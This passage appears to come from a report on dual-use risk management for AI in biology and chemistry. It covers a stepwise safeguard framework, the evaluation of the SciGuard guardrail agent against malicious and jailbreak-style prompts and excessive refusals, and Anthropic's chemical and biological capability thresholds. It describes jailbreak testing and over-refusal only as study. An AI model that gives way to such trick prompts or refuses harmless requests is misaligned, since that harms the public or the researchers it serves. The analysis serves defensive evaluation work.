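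The framework puts the possible responses in order. Researchers move to the next step if the earlier ones don't deal with the danger, and they consider the last two only if the remaining risk outweighs the benefits. The examples here are illustrative:

| Step | What the developers of a toxicity predictor might do |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing ethical guidance and regulations | Apply the university's rules on dual-use research |
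| Use off-the-shelf AI safeguards | Add a ready-made filter for suspicious requests |
| Build safeguards into the design | Limit each user to a few compounds a day and return only "pass" or "fail" |
| Take a different approach to the question | Test a short list of compounds in the laboratory instead |
| Choose a different question | Study how farmers could use less weedkiller |

Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) adds that researchers should assess the risks throughout the project and consult other stakeholders. Suitable design changes include restricting access, auditing the data for bias, and making the model's workings easier to understand. The team behind the framework included ethicists, lawyers and scientists, and a project could use a similar mix of people at the start, while the design is still easy to change.

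Trotsyuk and colleagues apply the steps to three areas: drug and chemical discovery, synthetic data, and ambient intelligence. Synthetic data here means artificial patient records, which protect privacy but could produce misleading results. Ambient intelligence means sensors that monitor patients but could also help a government spy on them. A framework built around weapons would miss the harms to patients in these last two areas.

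The framework's main attraction is that researchers can start without a numerical score. Existing rules and ready-made tools are usually cheap, so trying them first roughly follows the principle of spending where each unit of cost reduces risk the most. But this order can lead to a poor choice, because researchers may settle on the original plan before considering alternatives. Suppose a project has an expected benefit of 30 and an expected loss from misuse of 40. If safeguards costing 3 cut the loss to 25, the project is worth 2 overall, and the researchers would go ahead without considering a different approach with a benefit of 20 and a loss of 2, which needs no safeguards and is worth 18. It would be better to consider alternatives at the start, even if the original plan turns out to be acceptable.

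The rule for stopping also leaves the hardest comparison to judgement. Researchers might have to weigh faster drug development for thousands of patients against a tiny chance of mass poisoning. Those who have spent two years on a project shouldn't make that comparison alone.

By that stage the model may already exist. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) notes that the debate about biological models has centred on evaluations and built-in safeguards, which apply only after someone has developed the model. It argues for reviewing risks and benefits earlier. It also cites an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse, so few developers seem to have taken even the easiest first steps.

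### SciGuard

He and colleagues went directly from describing risks to building a safeguard called SciGuard, a language model agent that stands between users and scientific AI models. It combines each request with a set of safety principles and looks up relevant hazards and laws. It can also run tools such as a toxicity predictor before deciding whether and how to answer. It keeps a history of each user's requests, so it can detect a risky series of questions even if each one looks harmless.

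They tested it with 432 malicious requests about chemistry and biology. GPT-4 marked the answers for harmlessness from 1, for directly encouraging danger, to 5, for completely harmless. A second test used 60 prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and a third had 70 multiple-choice questions on the law. He and colleagues compared three language models with and without SciGuard:

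| Language model | Malicious requests (out of 5) | Trick prompts (out of 5) | Questions on the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.89 → 5.00 | 4.33 → 5.00 | 69% → 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.98 → 5.00 | 3.60 → 4.88 | 64% → 87% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.63 → 4.91 | 2.85 → 3.43 | 40% → 73% |

The first test left very little room for improvement, since GPT-4 was already within 0.11 points of a perfect score and Gemini within 0.02. The average also doesn't show how serious the remaining failures were. GPT-4 lost about 48 points over the 432 requests, which could mean 48 answers with a small potential for misuse or 12 that directly encouraged danger. Eliminating 12 dangerous answers could matter much more than eliminating 48 minor failures.

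The way SciGuard was tested also makes its perfect score less conclusive. Of the 432 requests, 255 were 85 requests each written three times, with the substance named differently each time, so the test had fewer than 432 independent attempts. SciGuard ran on GPT-4, and GPT-4 also marked its answers. Three people checked the marking on 60 answers and broadly agreed with it, but none of those answers came from SciGuard.

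The trick prompts left more room for improvement, partly because the team had discarded any prompt that GPT-4 resisted perfectly, which lowered its unaided score. SciGuard raised that score from 4.33 to 5.00. So did a much simpler defence, which adds a short reminder before and after each request telling the model to behave responsibly. By the logic of the budget example, a developer who cared only about such prompts should try the reminder first, since it costs almost nothing.

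The evidence for SciGuard is stronger on legal knowledge, where it raised GPT-4's accuracy by 16 percentage points. Most of this gain came from looking up the relevant laws. Without that step, accuracy fell to 64%, below that of GPT-4 alone.

He and colleagues also asked 115 harmless questions to check for excessive refusals. A program that refused everything scored 1.0 out of 5 for helpfulness. SciGuard scored 4.7, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4 alone, so it doesn't seem to have gained safety by refusing more often. But the helpfulness score measures whether an answer is a clear and relevant attempt, not whether it is correct. The small Llama 2 13B model scored 4.9, although it answered only 55% of a separate set of chemical safety questions correctly, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4. Accuracy matters more than helpfulness scores to a chemist who needs to know whether two substances are safe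 to mix.

He et al. chose SciGuard without using a risk score. They justify it by the need to judge context, compensate for the narrowness of scientific models, and adapt to different ethical norms. These are sensible design aims, but they don't show that a guardrail would reduce harm more than spending the same money on, say, checking who buys hazardous chemicals.

To make that comparison, a team would need to know what share of malicious users would go through the guardrail. If 30% of them used a protected service and the rest used freely available models, even a perfect guardrail would affect only that 30%. SciGuard could still be worthwhile for a company that runs a popular chemistry service whose users mostly have no other way to reach the models.

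### Tying safeguards to tested abilities

Capability thresholds connect a measurement to a decision more directly. A company states in advance that if a model has a given capability, certain safeguards must be in place. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* recommends fixing such thresholds for biological models before testing and linking them to specific responses.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to produce a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists the safeguards that go with CB-1, including real-time filters, controls on who is exempt from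 the filters, payments for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

Anthropic made a series of close decisions about CB-2 in 2026. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds as well. In September, it reached the same result for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the existing biological safeguards on the public version. In November, it decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2.

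A threshold has the same weakness as the edge of a matrix category. Mythos 5 could be just below CB-2 and a much weaker model just above CB-1, yet both would have the same label. Anthropic reduces the problem by offering the model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A mistaken judgement about CB-2 is therefore less dangerous than it would be if Anthropic released the model to everyone without safeguards.

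The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2, but doubted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such tests would catch a step change in advance. If successive models scored 30, 35 and 40 on a test with a danger level of 60, the company might expect to have four more releases to prepare. If the next model then scored 65, the company could still discover the danger before the public got access, but by then the model would exist, staff might be using it, and someone could steal it.

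Companies can leave a margin by triggering the stricter safeguards early, for example at a score of 45. This protects against a jump of up to 15 points but not a larger one, and past releases are a poor guide to how large a jump might be. The test could also miss a new ability that nobody thought to measure.

The tests also take a lot of human work. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need many people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it knew of dated from May. Trials with people are slow, and Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November.

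A company can also change how it defines a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted in August that Anthropic's wording on novel weapons now covered only whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considered that a reasonable main scenario but worried about examining no others. Mowshowitz also expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold. Revising a bad threshold is sensible, but outsiders lose much of the assurance a fixed threshold provides if the company can revise it after seeing the results.

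According to *Section 2*, another summary of the Mythos Preview assessment, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 places less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets the company consider evidence that falls just short of a threshold, but it also brings back some of the broad judgement that makes matrix ratings hard to check.

### What thresholds add and omit

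For grave misuse, a threshold has an advantage over a matrix because nobody has to estimate how many people want to cause harm. The company only has to measure what the model can do, though that is also difficult. Testers can run the same evaluation and compare results, which is harder to do with ratings like "rare" and "unlikely" that may rest only on impressions. The rule also specifies the safeguards, so a result triggers them without a separate debate about priorities.

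Laboratories can write their own simple thresholds. One of the example if–then rules from Luhachack and colleagues covers AI agents that turn a broad biological goal into a series of computer and laboratory tasks. If such an agent appears, evaluators check whether it only suggests ideas or can also order materials and control instruments. The responses include requiring human approval before the agent acts outside the computer and keeping logs that reveal any tampering. A laboratory could apply this rule as soon as it installs an agent, without estimating any probabilities.

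Thresholds don't show which safeguard gives the most protection for its cost. They can also burden people who cause none of the risk. A small university group that studies vaccines has to apply for access to Mythos, while a group that studies battery chemistry may get everything it needs from Fable. A stakeholder-based assessment would record this burden on the vaccine researchers and might lead the company to offer them a faster application process.

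The largest omission from Anthropic's thresholds is ordinary harm, such as invented references, biased patient data, leaked records or a missed patent. The thresholds concern catastrophic misuse and AI systems that could escape control or speed up AI research. The weedkiller laboratory's toxicity predictor would probably fall below any threshold for weapons development, but it could still let a harmful compound reach the trial field. To protect the workers there, the laboratory needs to estimate how often the predictor fails, list who gets hurt when it does, and compare how much harm each safeguard would prevent for its cost.
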